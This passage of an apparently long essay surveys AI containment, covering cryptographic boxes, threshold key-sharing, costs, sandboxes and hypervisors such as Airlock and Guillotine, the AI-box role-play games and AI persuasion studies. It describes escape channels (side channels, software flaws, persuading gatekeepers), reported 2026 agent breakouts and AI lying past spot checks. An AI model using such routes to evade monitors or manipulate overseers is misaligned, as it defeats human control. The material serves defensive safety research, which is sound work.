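|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum box | Not yet | On paper | Unknown | Unlikely |
| FHE box for a leading model | In principle | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| MPC box | Probably | Perhaps | Unknown | Perhaps |
| Shielded room, reset after each test | Yes | Yes | For some tests | If work starts early |
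| Permission prompts | Yes | Yes | Often not | Yes |

None of the columns is about security. A box could get a yes in all four and still fail to hold a strong AI.

### Revenue, buildings and delay

Boxing an AI takes computing power and also limits access to the AI. Companies develop capable AI mostly to sell or use it, so any limit on access reduces the return on their investment. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a post in favour of boxing, warns that adding information channels is one of the most effective ways to weaken a box, because the AI can use them to manipulate researchers. But Matthew Green, in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), argues that nobody can perfectly isolate an agent and still expect useful work from it, since it needs databases, software tools and often the internet. Isolation can also make tests less informative,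 because a fully isolated AI can easily tell that it is being tested.

The 2024 writer adds that if the most capable model costs only slightly more to run than one that is just good enough, companies will use the most capable one for everything, including jobs that don't need it. Restricting access to it would then cost them more. But the writer also thinks that strict boxing is probably unnecessary for an AI no smarter than an average person, so a company could limit its loss by boxing its strongest system and continuing to sell weaker ones.

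The cost of new buildings matters less than lost revenue. A strict box might need a guarded facility with no network connection and radio shielding. The writer expects this to be a mostly fixed cost, small compared with the others, but thinks waiting more than a year for the building could be a serious problem in a market where six months makes a substantial difference. If the facility costs $1 billion and the model would earn $1 billion a month, a year's wait loses $12 billion in revenue, 12 times the cost of the building.

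We can turn the six months into a limit on overhead. If developers' computing power grows fivefold a year, it grows about 2.2-fold in six months. A developer that can tolerate falling six months behind can accept about a 2.2-fold overhead on all its computing, which rules out even a threefold slowdown. If only 1% of the computing happens in the box, the limit for that part rises to about 125-fold. MPC might meet that limit, but current FHE would not.

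### Whether developers would pay

LessWrong's reference page *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned AI performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the AI destroys all its performance, so people have to choose between an unaligned AI and none. For the cases in between, Christiano distinguishes between making companies and governments more willing to accept the tax and reducing the tax. The feasibility argument gives reason for pessimism about both approaches.

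There are good reasons to doubt that AI companies would be willing to use a secure box. Green concluded that, as of summer 2026, OpenAI had effectively no security team with clear authority to overrule the researchers who ran its training and evaluations. This didn't surprise him, because the researchers' work is directly related to how the company plans to make money, while security mostly gets in their way. A box that made their work 1,000 times slower would have had little chance of being adopted.

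But accidents can change what a company will accept. After AI agents broke out of its test environments in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and, according to Green, hurriedly began hiring security staff. A pause of weeks or months still delays a developer far less than encrypting everything with FHE, which would set it back several years.

Laws could change more, since a containment requirement hurts a company less when its competitors must meet it too. The 2024 writer replies that a mandate would take more regulatory coordination than exists. A commenter on the proposal to fund FHE research was more hopeful, arguing that policymakers like simple ideas such as containment and are comfortable starting on them years in advance. The commenter also argued that spending more on containment doesn't put any laboratory or country behind in the near term. That is true of research on boxes,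 but requiring laboratories to use an expensive box would slow them down.

The writer expects laboratories to decide at some point that a model is too dangerous to run without expensive safeguards. They will probably decide this too late because of the expense. If so, that is a reason to design boxes before anyone is willing to pay for them, since a laboratory that has just had a bad scare can't wait years for a design. *The AGI Containment Problem* similarly notes that technical standards take a long time to establish, and that software usually needs years of development and inspection before people trust it where safety is critical.

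### Less burdensome boxes

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy argued in 2016 that less burdensome containment could still reduce the risk. They call containment light if it burdens a developer about as much as developing and using a software library, medium if it noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy if it severely hinders the work or makes the AI much less useful. Putting the computer's off switch within easy reach adds almost no burden. Limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would be effective against persuasion but make the AI much harder to study and use.

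They thought nothing beyond light containment was necessary for the AI research of 2016, or likely to be adopted. They also thought light containment would probably not be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. They therefore wanted more work on heavy schemes too, as a "gold standard", and noted that nobody seemed to have worked out which cheaper measures were most effective.

A cheap box can give its owners false confidence if the AI inside turns out to be stronger than they expected. Matching the box to the AI only works if they know how capable the AI is, and *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that the first AI with human-level general intelligence may emerge unexpectedly from a system designed for a narrower range of tasks. Researchers would then be running it in a cheap box. A developer can reduce this risk by stating in advance the level of ability each box is meant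 to contain, testing for that level often, and moving the AI to a stronger box well before it reaches that level. The stronger box has to exist by then, so developers still need expensive boxes even if they start with cheap ones.

### Christiano's later doubts

Years after proposing the FHE box, Christiano commented in a discussion about whether to fund FHE research for AI safety. He wrote that the box's overhead was very unlikely to be acceptable and that even a factor of 10 "seems like pushing it a whole lot." He guessed that even a random investment in security or cryptography would do more good. Another commenter noted that FHE already has great commercial uses, so a prize would add little to the existing incentives.

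Christiano's main doubt is that a box might hold an AI that was never the biggest danger, even if the box were perfect and required no extra resources. He expects companies to deploy AI widely or use it freely in their own work, and he thinks these systems will cause plenty of trouble well before an AI used in an extremely limited way could transform the world. He also doubts that side-channel attacks by a very sophisticated AI are an important part of the problem. He would prefer ordinary protection against them, which would take a tiny fraction of the resources, and more caution about how people use an AI's outputs and whether they let it pursue plans they don't understand.

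The breakouts of 2026 fit these doubts fairly well, since the agents got out through software flaws and network connections rather than through heat or radio noise. But the agents were in training and testing at the time, when a box is easiest to justify. A developer who keeps each new model in a box until it passes its tests can still deploy it widely afterwards. Christiano's objection is much stronger against a plan to keep an AI boxed permanently and rely on its answers.

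### What theoretical schemes are good for

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Christiano described a way to quarantine dangerous code "at great expense", and didn't claim it was practical. He hoped at a minimum to show that putting an AI in a box might not be catastrophic. When a commenter objected that he was bound to have missed something, he answered that the weak point was the test for friendliness, not the quarantine.

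This is useful to know even if nobody ever builds the box. A laboratory needs a way to decide which AI to release, whether it has unlimited money and a perfect quarantine or only a cheap sandbox. The laboratory with the sandbox might not notice this if it spent all its time fixing leaks. Precise schemes are also easier to refute. Terrisse could find the flaw in his plan before anyone relied on it because the scheme he had chosen specified exactly what the computer would do to each bit.

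None of this shows that research on FHE boxes is the best use of anyone's time. The feasibility argument is a fairly convincing reason not to do much more of it, but a less convincing reason to stop looking for other secure schemes, because it doesn't show how many resources those would require.

### Who holds the keys

If somebody paid for a cryptographic box and it worked, whoever held the key would decide whether and when to release a system that might be far more capable than any person. The 2024 essay warns that tighter restrictions on access concentrate more power in the people who still have access. It suggests that their misuse of the system could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI, but does not estimate either risk.

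A company with an unreleased model on an ordinary server also has this power, but encryption could make misuse harder to notice. Employees can inspect what an ordinary model is doing, but if the model were encrypted, they would see only random-looking numbers. Christiano's limited key, which decrypts only approved outputs, would shift power from the owner to whoever writes the approval test.

The essay's remedy is threshold cryptography, which splits a key among n parties so that any m of them can decrypt but fewer can't. It works like the shares in MPC, with the key hidden on a curve of degree m − 1, which takes m points to recover. The proposed scheme has four steps:

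1. Each of n trusted parties, such as representatives of different countries or institutions, receives a share of the FHE key.
2. The parties encrypt the program that will train, align and test the AI, and divide the data and code among themselves.
3. They run the program together under MPC.
4. If the AI passes its tests, at least m parties combine their shares to decrypt the result.

One group can hold the keys while another runs the computers. This makes coordination harder, but also makes it harder for any single party to take control.

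A higher m makes misuse less likely but makes it harder to decrypt a safe result. Suppose there are five parties, and each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to misuse the AI. If three have to agree, the chance that enough of them are willing is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. If all five have to agree, it is 0.001%. But if each party also has a 10% chance of losing its share or refusing to cooperate, requiring all five leaves a 41% chance that nobody can decrypt even a safe result. A box can tolerate this better than a bank could, because the AI stays encrypted when the parties fail to agree, but an owner who has paid for the run may be tempted to keep a spare key.

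These figures are too optimistic if the parties influence one another, as allied governments or companies with the same investors might. The parties must also all meet and agree on the scheme beforehand, so they already form a coalition. The 2024 writer doubts governments would be ideal representatives of humanity, and thinks a developer who builds AI to gain power has little reason to share it.

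An AI's owner can keep sole control of its output even when several parties share the computation. In Terrisse's MPC box, the three parties send their shares of the result back to the owner, who alone learns what the AI produced. The owner needs only two of the three to cooperate, since two shares are enough to reconstruct the result. To share control, the parties would have to keep their shares until they had agreed on what to release and to whom.

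The writer suggests making the output public, for example on a blockchain, so that a few parties can't secretly keep the AI's answers for themselves. But a manipulative message would then reach everyone instead of a few trained readers, and the writer doesn't resolve this dilemma. A compromise would be to publish a record of every decryption without its contents, so that outsiders could see that the parties had used their keys.

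## Designs that could be built

Until encrypted AI becomes practical, a laboratory that wants to box an AI has to use existing parts, such as separate computers, virtual machines, shielded rooms and logs. Engineers developed most of these to guard against spies and malware. An AI under test poses a different problem because it may find bugs that nobody knew about, and its owners have to study it closely while it runs.

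### What an AI container has to do

In 2016, *The AGI Containment Problem* turned the aim of boxing into a list of engineering requirements. Its example is an AI that learns to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players already exploit bugs in such games to skip levels and even run their own code. To the AI, these bugs are part of its world, and the software that runs the game may have bugs too. The AI could therefore break out of the game even if nobody gave it the goal of escaping.

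Ideally, a contained AI would behave like a series of deterministic function calls, in which the same input always gives the same output and nothing else changes. This leads to six requirements:

1. The AI has no inputs or outputs that its developers don't know about. This covers radio interference and deleted files on a disk as well as the internet.
2. The AI can't alter logs or debugging information, so a programmer who inspects it sees the computation it really performed.
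3. Automatic checks, or tripwires, can shut the AI down, and the AI can neither remove them nor examine them in detail.
4. Developers can repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result.
5. Developers can restore the hardware to its original state after a test. The AI must therefore never be able to rewrite firmware, the software built into devices.
6. Experiments that share hardware can't exchange information.

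No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues reported that every major sandbox and virtual machine product they examined had critical vulnerabilities that researchers had found within the previous two years. They divided containment into seven subproblems: the threat model, the trade-off between security and usability, concrete mechanisms, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation, which means that the failure of one part should not make the whole container fail.

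The guidelines also redefine the classes of containment. In 2016 a heavy measure was one that severely hindered the work, but the 2017 definition requires strong theoretical reasons to believe that even a superintelligence could not get around the measure. Medium measures, such as specialised hardware, keep costs within the same order of magnitude. Light measures, such as firewalls and software sandboxes, are those researchers will adopt because they are convenient.

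This scheme is slightly awkward because it defines heavy containment by security and the other classes by cost, so a measure that is both expensive and unproven has no obvious place. For example, Babcock and colleagues count putting the data centre somewhere very inaccessible as heavy, although distance does not stop an AI from persuading the people who read its output.

### Existing parts, layer by layer

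**Separate hardware.** A computer with no network connection removes the most obvious way out, and if nothing else runs on it, no other program can monitor its load. A leading model needs more than one computer, so Babcock and colleagues expected to need a cluster of machines connected to one another but not to the internet, each with a trusted enforcement program. Researchers lose online tools, and some may connect something without permission to get around a technical problem. Even with an air gap, radio signals, the power supply and people who carry data in or out remain possible ways out.

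**Virtual machines.** A hypervisor is a program that divides a physical computer into virtual ones, each with its own operating system. It keeps the AI away from the host's files, devices and firmware. An operating-system sandbox is lighter because it only restricts the requests a program can make to an operating system it shares with other programs. Both remain vulnerable to bugs in the barrier, and programs on a shared processor can still affect one another's timing. GPUs are particularly hard to isolate because their drivers are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware.

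Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both methods in commercial use. Claude Code, a programming agent, runs in an operating-system sandbox that blocks network access by default, which cut permission prompts by 84%. Claude Cowork, for office work, first ran inside a full virtual machine that had access only to the folders its user had chosen.

The virtual machine had two drawbacks. Customers' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it, so administrators had to collect logs afterwards instead of watching live. If the machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program outside and left only the code that the agent runs inside. The company says this had little effect on security, but the drawbacks that prompted the change are the kind of pressure that the 2017 guidelines predicted.

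**One-way data links.** A data diode can be as simple as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Researchers can point it inward to send data to the AI without opening a return path, or outward so that the AI can deliver answers or logs but can't probe the machine that receives them. An AI behind a diode can't browse the internet, which requires two-way traffic, and the sender can't tell whether a file arrived intact. The diode also doesn't filter what passes through it in the permitted direction.

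**Radio shielding.** *The AGI Containment Problem* notes that the technology for blocking a computer's radio signals exists but is mainly military. Each cable and door needs special treatment, which makes routine work in the room tedious. Shielding alone doesn't hide the computer's power consumption, which an AI could vary to send a signal by changing what it calculates. A battery or a constant artificial load would reduce that signal.

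**Full reset.** Restoring the machine after each test stops an AI from leaving information for later runs, though it can't take back a message that somebody has already read. It also erases anything useful the AI learned, so researchers can't study how it behaves over months. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews DeltaBox, which saves and restores an agent's state in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed. DeltaBox restores much less than the secure reset of 2016, which also covers firmware.

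**Logging.** Logs let people find out which channels the AI used, but they don't close any of them. They take up storage and somebody's time, and they give the AI a way to reach whoever reads them. *The AGI Containment Problem* advises great care even with log files once an AI is intelligent enough. Tripwires can react faster than people. Babcock and colleagues distinguish technical tripwires, which might detect that a program has modified itself, from semantic ones, which might detect a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017 they thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, and they warned that developers might switch off any tripwire that gave too many false alarms.

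Both papers recommend combining layers of different kinds, because similar layers tend to have similar weaknesses. If three layers each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail 0.1% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because two layers may depend on the same operating system, and an AI that can get through one layer is more likely than average to get through the next.

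### Separating the agent from its supervisor

A log or a policy is of little use if the AI can reach the program that enforces it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts that program, the supervisor, in a separate virtual machine from the agent and its tools. Both are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the computer's own operating system.

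The agent's machine connects to the outside only through the supervisor, with one connection for files and one for network traffic. The supervisor checks each request against the user's policy. It keeps the real passwords and gives the agent fake ones, which it swaps for the real ones in approved requests. Records of the agent's actions go to an external append-only ledger, and a new encrypted web connection opens only after its record is there.

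These rules should hold even if the agent takes complete control of its own virtual machine. If it also compromised the supervisor, the rules would no longer bind it, but records already in the ledger would survive. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and the misuse of services the policy allows, and say the design reduces covert channels without eliminating them. The guarantees also depend on the processor, its firmware and a complete Linux system in the supervisor's machine.

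Unlike many box designs, Airlock has a working prototype. Across 12 tasks, each run six times, Airlock raised the average time by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, and adding the ledger raised it to 95.0 seconds. These differences are partly due to chance, because agents don't take the same steps every time. The tasks that used the disk most were even 4% faster with Airlock. The agent's local work took 28% longer per step, but users would hardly notice because more than 70% of the time was spent waiting for the model. No commercial processor had the necessary features yet, so the tests ran on a development board that imitated them.

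The model in these tests, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran on OpenAI's servers, outside both virtual machines. Airlock therefore confines the program that acts on the model's behalf, not the model itself. This is reasonable for a company that rents its AI from someone else. A laboratory worried about its own model would also have to protect the machines that run it, and we can infer little from the 7% figure about how much overhead that would add.

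### Guillotine, a hypervisor for hostile models

In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose a box for the model itself. They assume the model has been trained and deployed, and may be actively malicious. It might study the box to learn how to escape, or try to improve itself without limit. They trust the hypervisor, its special hardware, the physical safeguards and a program that detects misbehaviour, but only partly trust the human administrators.

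A normal hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the programs it controls, and traces of its activity remain in memory caches and other shared circuits. Guillotine has separate hypervisor cores and model cores, each kind with its own memory, and no wire leads from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read or change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, erase leftover data from its circuits or switch it off. They can also stop the model from creating new executable code.

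The model can reach a network, disk or GPU only through a port. It writes a request in a small area of shared memory and alerts a hypervisor core, which inspects the request and operates the device on the model's behalf. A limit on the rate of alerts prevents the model from overwhelming the hypervisor. Mickens and colleagues also want a formal proof that the hypervisor's software is correct, like those other researchers have produced for small operating systems. When a Guillotine machine contacts another computer, it identifies itself as the host of a potentially dangerous AI, and it refuses connections from other Guillotine machines so that their models can't improve one another.

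The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under normal supervision |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some ports or logs more |
| Severed | All ports close, but investigators can still examine the model |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the cables |
| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables, so people must replace them |
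| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical method destroys the installation |

The software can move the system only to a stricter level. Administrators can relax the level if five of the seven agree, while three are enough to tighten it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system goes offline.

An AI that wanted more freedom would have to persuade five of the seven administrators. It would also need five to block a stricter level, since the other two couldn't supply the three votes required. If each administrator had an independent 10% chance of giving in, the chance of at least five giving in would be about 0.02%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 23%. These chances may not be independent, though, because an argument that persuades one administrator may well persuade the others.

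The last part of the proposal is legal. Governments would require dangerous models to run on such machines, and inspectors would check the hardware and the kill switches in person. Companies that complied would face less liability if their AI caused harm anyway.

Mickens and colleagues did not build a prototype or measure anything. Some parts have precedents, such as Apple's protection against new code in its operating system's kernel, but the division between processor cores needs new chips. They accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run but don't estimate by how much. The increase could be large because GPUs do most of an AI's computing and all access to them would go through the hypervisor. The paper specifies a private connection for inspecting the model cores' ordinary memory but no equivalent for the memory on GPUs, where most of a large model is usually stored.

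The biggest gap is the detector. At the standard level the model may send any output through its ports, so safety depends on noticing when it misbehaves. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and suggest several existing methods for it. Their kill switches work only if the detector or an administrator detects the danger in time, and destroying the installation doesn't help if a copy of the model exists elsewhere. The threat model also leaves out training, although several of the agents that broke out in 2026 were in training at the time.

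### Grading sandboxes

"Sandboxed" can mean anything from a folder restriction to a separate virtual machine, so buyers can't tell much from the word. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in 2026, divides sandboxing into seven layers and scores each from 0 to 4 for strength:

- 0 means that nothing enforces the restriction.
- 1 means that the program inside can ignore it.
- 2 means that separate software enforces it, although an operator can change the settings.
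- 3 means that the core of the operating system enforces it and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- 4 means that hardware enforces it or that the thing to be protected isn't in the box at all.

A second score, from 0 to 3, covers how finely a control can distinguish between actions. The strength scores show why georgebuilds recommends stacking products. Here E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in small virtual machines, is combined with Warden, a policy tool:

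| Layer | E2B | Warden | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Limits on computing resources | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Files | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Passwords and keys | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of actions | none | 2 | 2 |
| Logs | 1 | 2 | 2 |

E2B isolates the agent well but leaves passwords where the agent can read them. Adding Warden improves this, but scoring the pair by taking the higher score in each row assumes that each product works as well with the other as it does alone. The scoring rules in *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* partly address this problem. Under these rules, a control that runs inside the virtual machine can't be stronger than the machine's isolation, because a program that escapes the machine also escapes the control. The rules give no score for human approval, on the grounds that the person provides the protection.

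The scale grades the type of mechanism, not how well it is built. Two virtual machines both get a 4 for separation even if one has a much worse record of bugs. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) assesses implementation quality more directly by comparing the software's exposure to attack, its past vulnerabilities and how quickly its developers fix them.

The taxonomy's first version covers 26 products and is awaiting community review. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, praises it but notes that its scores come almost entirely from documentation rather than tests. He adds that it does not score what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown, or how quickly a warning reaches a person. Guillotine's isolation levels and regular signals address these matters, so a grading scheme could reasonably include them.

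### Which requirements the designs meet

The six requirements of 2016 are a stricter test than the taxonomy because they also cover whether researchers can trust their experiments. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) similarly treats isolation as support for one safety claim and requires further evidence for the others.

| Requirement | Airlock (prototype) | Guillotine (proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Fewer, but timing and shared hardware remain | Separate cores would remove many |
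| Trustworthy logs | Yes, while the supervisor is secure | Yes, if built as described |
| Automatic checks | For files and connections | Yes, but with no specified detector |
| Repeatable tests | Not promised | Partly, through logs of internal states |
| Secure reset | Not promised | Partly, by clearing the model cores |
| Separate experiments | Agents share memory only with their supervisor | Separate hardware and no links between boxes |

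In normal use, neither design meets the common definition of a box, since both let the AI contact outside services. The locked-room computer that prints one answer a day would come closer, especially with shielding. None of these designs meets the cryptographic standard, since they all run the AI unencrypted. They can stop the AI from persuading its reader only by restricting what it can say.

Most of these layers make failure less likely but don't rule it out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls the assurance from ordinary sandboxing "empirical", meaning it covers only the attacks people have tested. The paper offers a mathematical proof for one layer, the framework that turns an AI's decisions into actions.

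Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a proof-checking program, to verify that PocketFlow, a small framework for AI agents, never carries out an action that a policy forbids. Suppose an AI can choose only from a fixed list of actions, such as reading a file or making a payment, and the policy forbids payments above $100. They represent the AI as a procedure that may return any action on the list, with any amount. Dafny confirms that the framework never makes a forbidden payment, whatever the procedure returns, so the proof needs no assumption about the AI's intelligence or goals. The computability theorems don't rule out this proof because it concerns one ordinary program.

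The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the framework. Bugs in the operating system or the hardware could let the AI bypass it, and Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend putting a sandbox underneath the framework. The proof also doesn't cover whether a message is true. If the policy allows the AI to send its user a paragraph of text, the framework will deliver the paragraph even if it is deceptive.

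## Experiments and arguments about the human gatekeeper

The common definition of a box also requires that the AI can't talk its human contact into releasing it, and no proof about software can guarantee this. The evidence comes from role-plays between people and from experiments in which AI systems try to change people's minds. The role-plays test whether someone would release an AI, but they have almost no controls. The well-controlled experiments involve much easier decisions.

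### The role-play games

Yudkowsky played his first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell and his second in July 2002 against David McFadzean, both over private text chat. He played the AI and promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in. Both let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards as a guide for later games:

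- The AI player can promise anything within the story, but can't offer or threaten anything real.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time, but can resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or simply refusing to be convinced.
- The gatekeeper decides alone and can't consult friends or a committee.
- The AI player decides how any test in the story turns out. If the AI player claims to have supplied a cure for cancer, the gatekeeper can't reply that it killed the patients.
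- If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can skip the week.
- Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxes for superhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how such an AI could persuade them to let it out. He relaxed the policy for three more games after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped playing, having got out in three of five games.

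Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games, more than Yudkowsky did. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, Corwin approached his subjects and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. The page reports that gatekeepers let the AI out on "many - but not all" occasions across both men's games. It gives no count of Corwin's wins, so his success rate can't be calculated from it.

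Later players had mixed results. After winning a game, a player called Tuxedage received so many challenges that he accepted only the two highest bidders, and he lost to both. One of these games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words, at stakes of $300 to play and another $750 if he won. By the end of 2013 he reported three wins and three losses. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a win for the AI player, while *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a failed attempt to get out.

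### What the games can show

Yudkowsky devised the game to answer people who were sure that nothing an AI could type would change their minds. A single release refutes that claim for the person who made it, particularly since the persuader was only human. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The games are very weak evidence of how often gatekeepers would give in. Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers were volunteers, and at first he accepted only those with firm views about boxing. Even if they had been a random sample, three releases out of five would be compatible with any true rate from about 15% to 95%.

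Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games but only one of the three high-stakes ones, which might mean that gatekeepers hold out when they have real money to lose. But even if the stakes made no difference, his three wins would have included both low-stakes games 30% of the time. The gatekeeper who released him in a high-stakes game later wrote that he hadn't cared about the money and was mainly curious about the methods. That gatekeeper still favours boxing, so Yudkowsky can't have persuaded him with a general argument against boxes.

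Yudkowsky has never published the text of his games, as Bloom and Multicore note. He thinks readers who saw it would insist they wouldn't have been convinced. But without the text, no one can check whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that applies only to a game, such as wanting other people to take the danger of AI more seriously. As a partial remedy, one reader, Hal Finney, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand to see how firm the commitment was.

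The games also had no control condition. To measure the effect of the persuasion, somebody would need to run similar games in which the AI player asks once for release and then makes small talk for two hours.

Some of the rules help the AI player and others help the gatekeeper. A commenter on one of the lost games said he would want to think about a real AI's arguments overnight and ask other people about them, which the rules forbid. But a real gatekeeper might have to hold out for years, against a better persuader, and a real AI could also win by trickery. We can't tell from the games which of these differences matters more.

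### Controlled experiments on AI persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat about a neutral topic, and didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person.

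The human persuaders had a strong incentive to try hard, since the top performers in the selected groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament group came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The 56 debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues and got about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
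|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, which puts the gap before coaching at 6.0 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AI's average.

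Most of the AI's lead seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The comparison with the unrestricted AI is more useful for evaluating a box. Shortening the AI's replies by about four fifths and slowing them down reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points out of roughly 14, or 30%. The restricted AI still persuaded people as well as some of the best debaters in the world.

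The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Whether participants felt their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false. This is a concern for a gatekeeper who relies on noticing when the AI is lying, although participants had no particular reason to look for lies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes an earlier study in which language models also beat paid human persuaders at steering people towards right or wrong answers.

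In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a neutral chatbot, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

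### Donors and gatekeepers

The donors in these experiments broke no rule by giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. They risked very little, and nobody had warned them against the person or machine asking for the money. Gatekeepers, by contrast, have instructions to refuse, know they are dealing with an AI that may be lying, and could cause a disaster by giving in. They can also prepare, whereas the donors had no training in how to resist.

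It is also hard to infer the chance of a release from an average shift in opinion. If gatekeepers rated releasing the AI at 5 out of 100, a shift of 13 points would bring them to 18, and probably none of them would open the box. Even a large change of opinion may not lead to action, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

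But a box fails if the AI persuades its gatekeeper even once, and average effects don't show how much the most persuadable people change their minds. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. If a trained gatekeeper had only a one in 1,000 chance of giving in during each conversation, and the conversations were independent, the chance of at least one release in 1,000 conversations would still be about 63%. A release would not be undone when the persuasive effect faded.

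An AI could ask for a slightly larger channel, a new tool or an exception to a tedious rule, and may never need to ask for its release. These requests are more like a small donation than the single decision to release the AI in Yudkowsky's game, so the donation experiment may be more relevant to them.

In one well-known case, an insider broke real rules. Blake Lemoine, an engineer testing Google's chatbot LaMDA, came to believe that it was "a sweet kid". He published confidential information about it and invited a lawyer to represent it, and Google fired him. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* uses this case to argue that even a weak AI with no plan to manipulate anyone can lead someone to do this. The case does show that a technically trained employee with a job to lose can react this way. But Lemoine wasn't guarding a box, and to estimate how common such reactions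 are, we would need to know how many other people tested LaMDA without having one.

### Precautions for an oracle

Since nobody can guarantee that a gatekeeper will resist, researchers have looked for ways to limit what the AI can use to persuade one. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to *Thinking inside the box*, discusses several precautions for an AI that only answers questions. It warns that a real oracle would be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky, more like a committee of extremely convincing people thinking at high speed.

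The simplest precaution is to let the AI answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Manipulating people with a long argument then takes many more questions. Allowing the AI to give the first three digits of a probability lets each answer carry more information, but its owners may need fewer follow-up questions, so the total risk could rise or fall. Neither limit prevents the AI from steering people through the content of its answers, for example by recommending one line of research over another.

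A full reset after each run would also stop the AI from remembering which arguments worked on a particular reader. Running it inside nested virtual machines might leave a very technically skilled AI unsure whether it had reached the real world. Restricting what the AI is told about the world probably helps less, since it could infer a lot from the questions it is asked.

The owners can also check a random sample of answers. They ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and choose which answers to check after the AI has given them, so that it can't behave well only on the tests. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers are all right, the owners can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the AI's answers are wrong. This tests general reliability well, but it is unlikely to catch a rare lie. If the AI lies in one of a million answers, checking 1,000 of them has a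 0.1% chance of finding the lie.

Another precaution is to put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate. A lie works only if they all tell the same one, so each may find it safer to tell the truth. This conflicts with keeping answers short. Two oracles that lie independently will almost never give the same ten-digit number, but they will always give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, because there is only one possible lie. Similar oracles might also predict one another's lies, as commenters pointed out about Christiano's genies.

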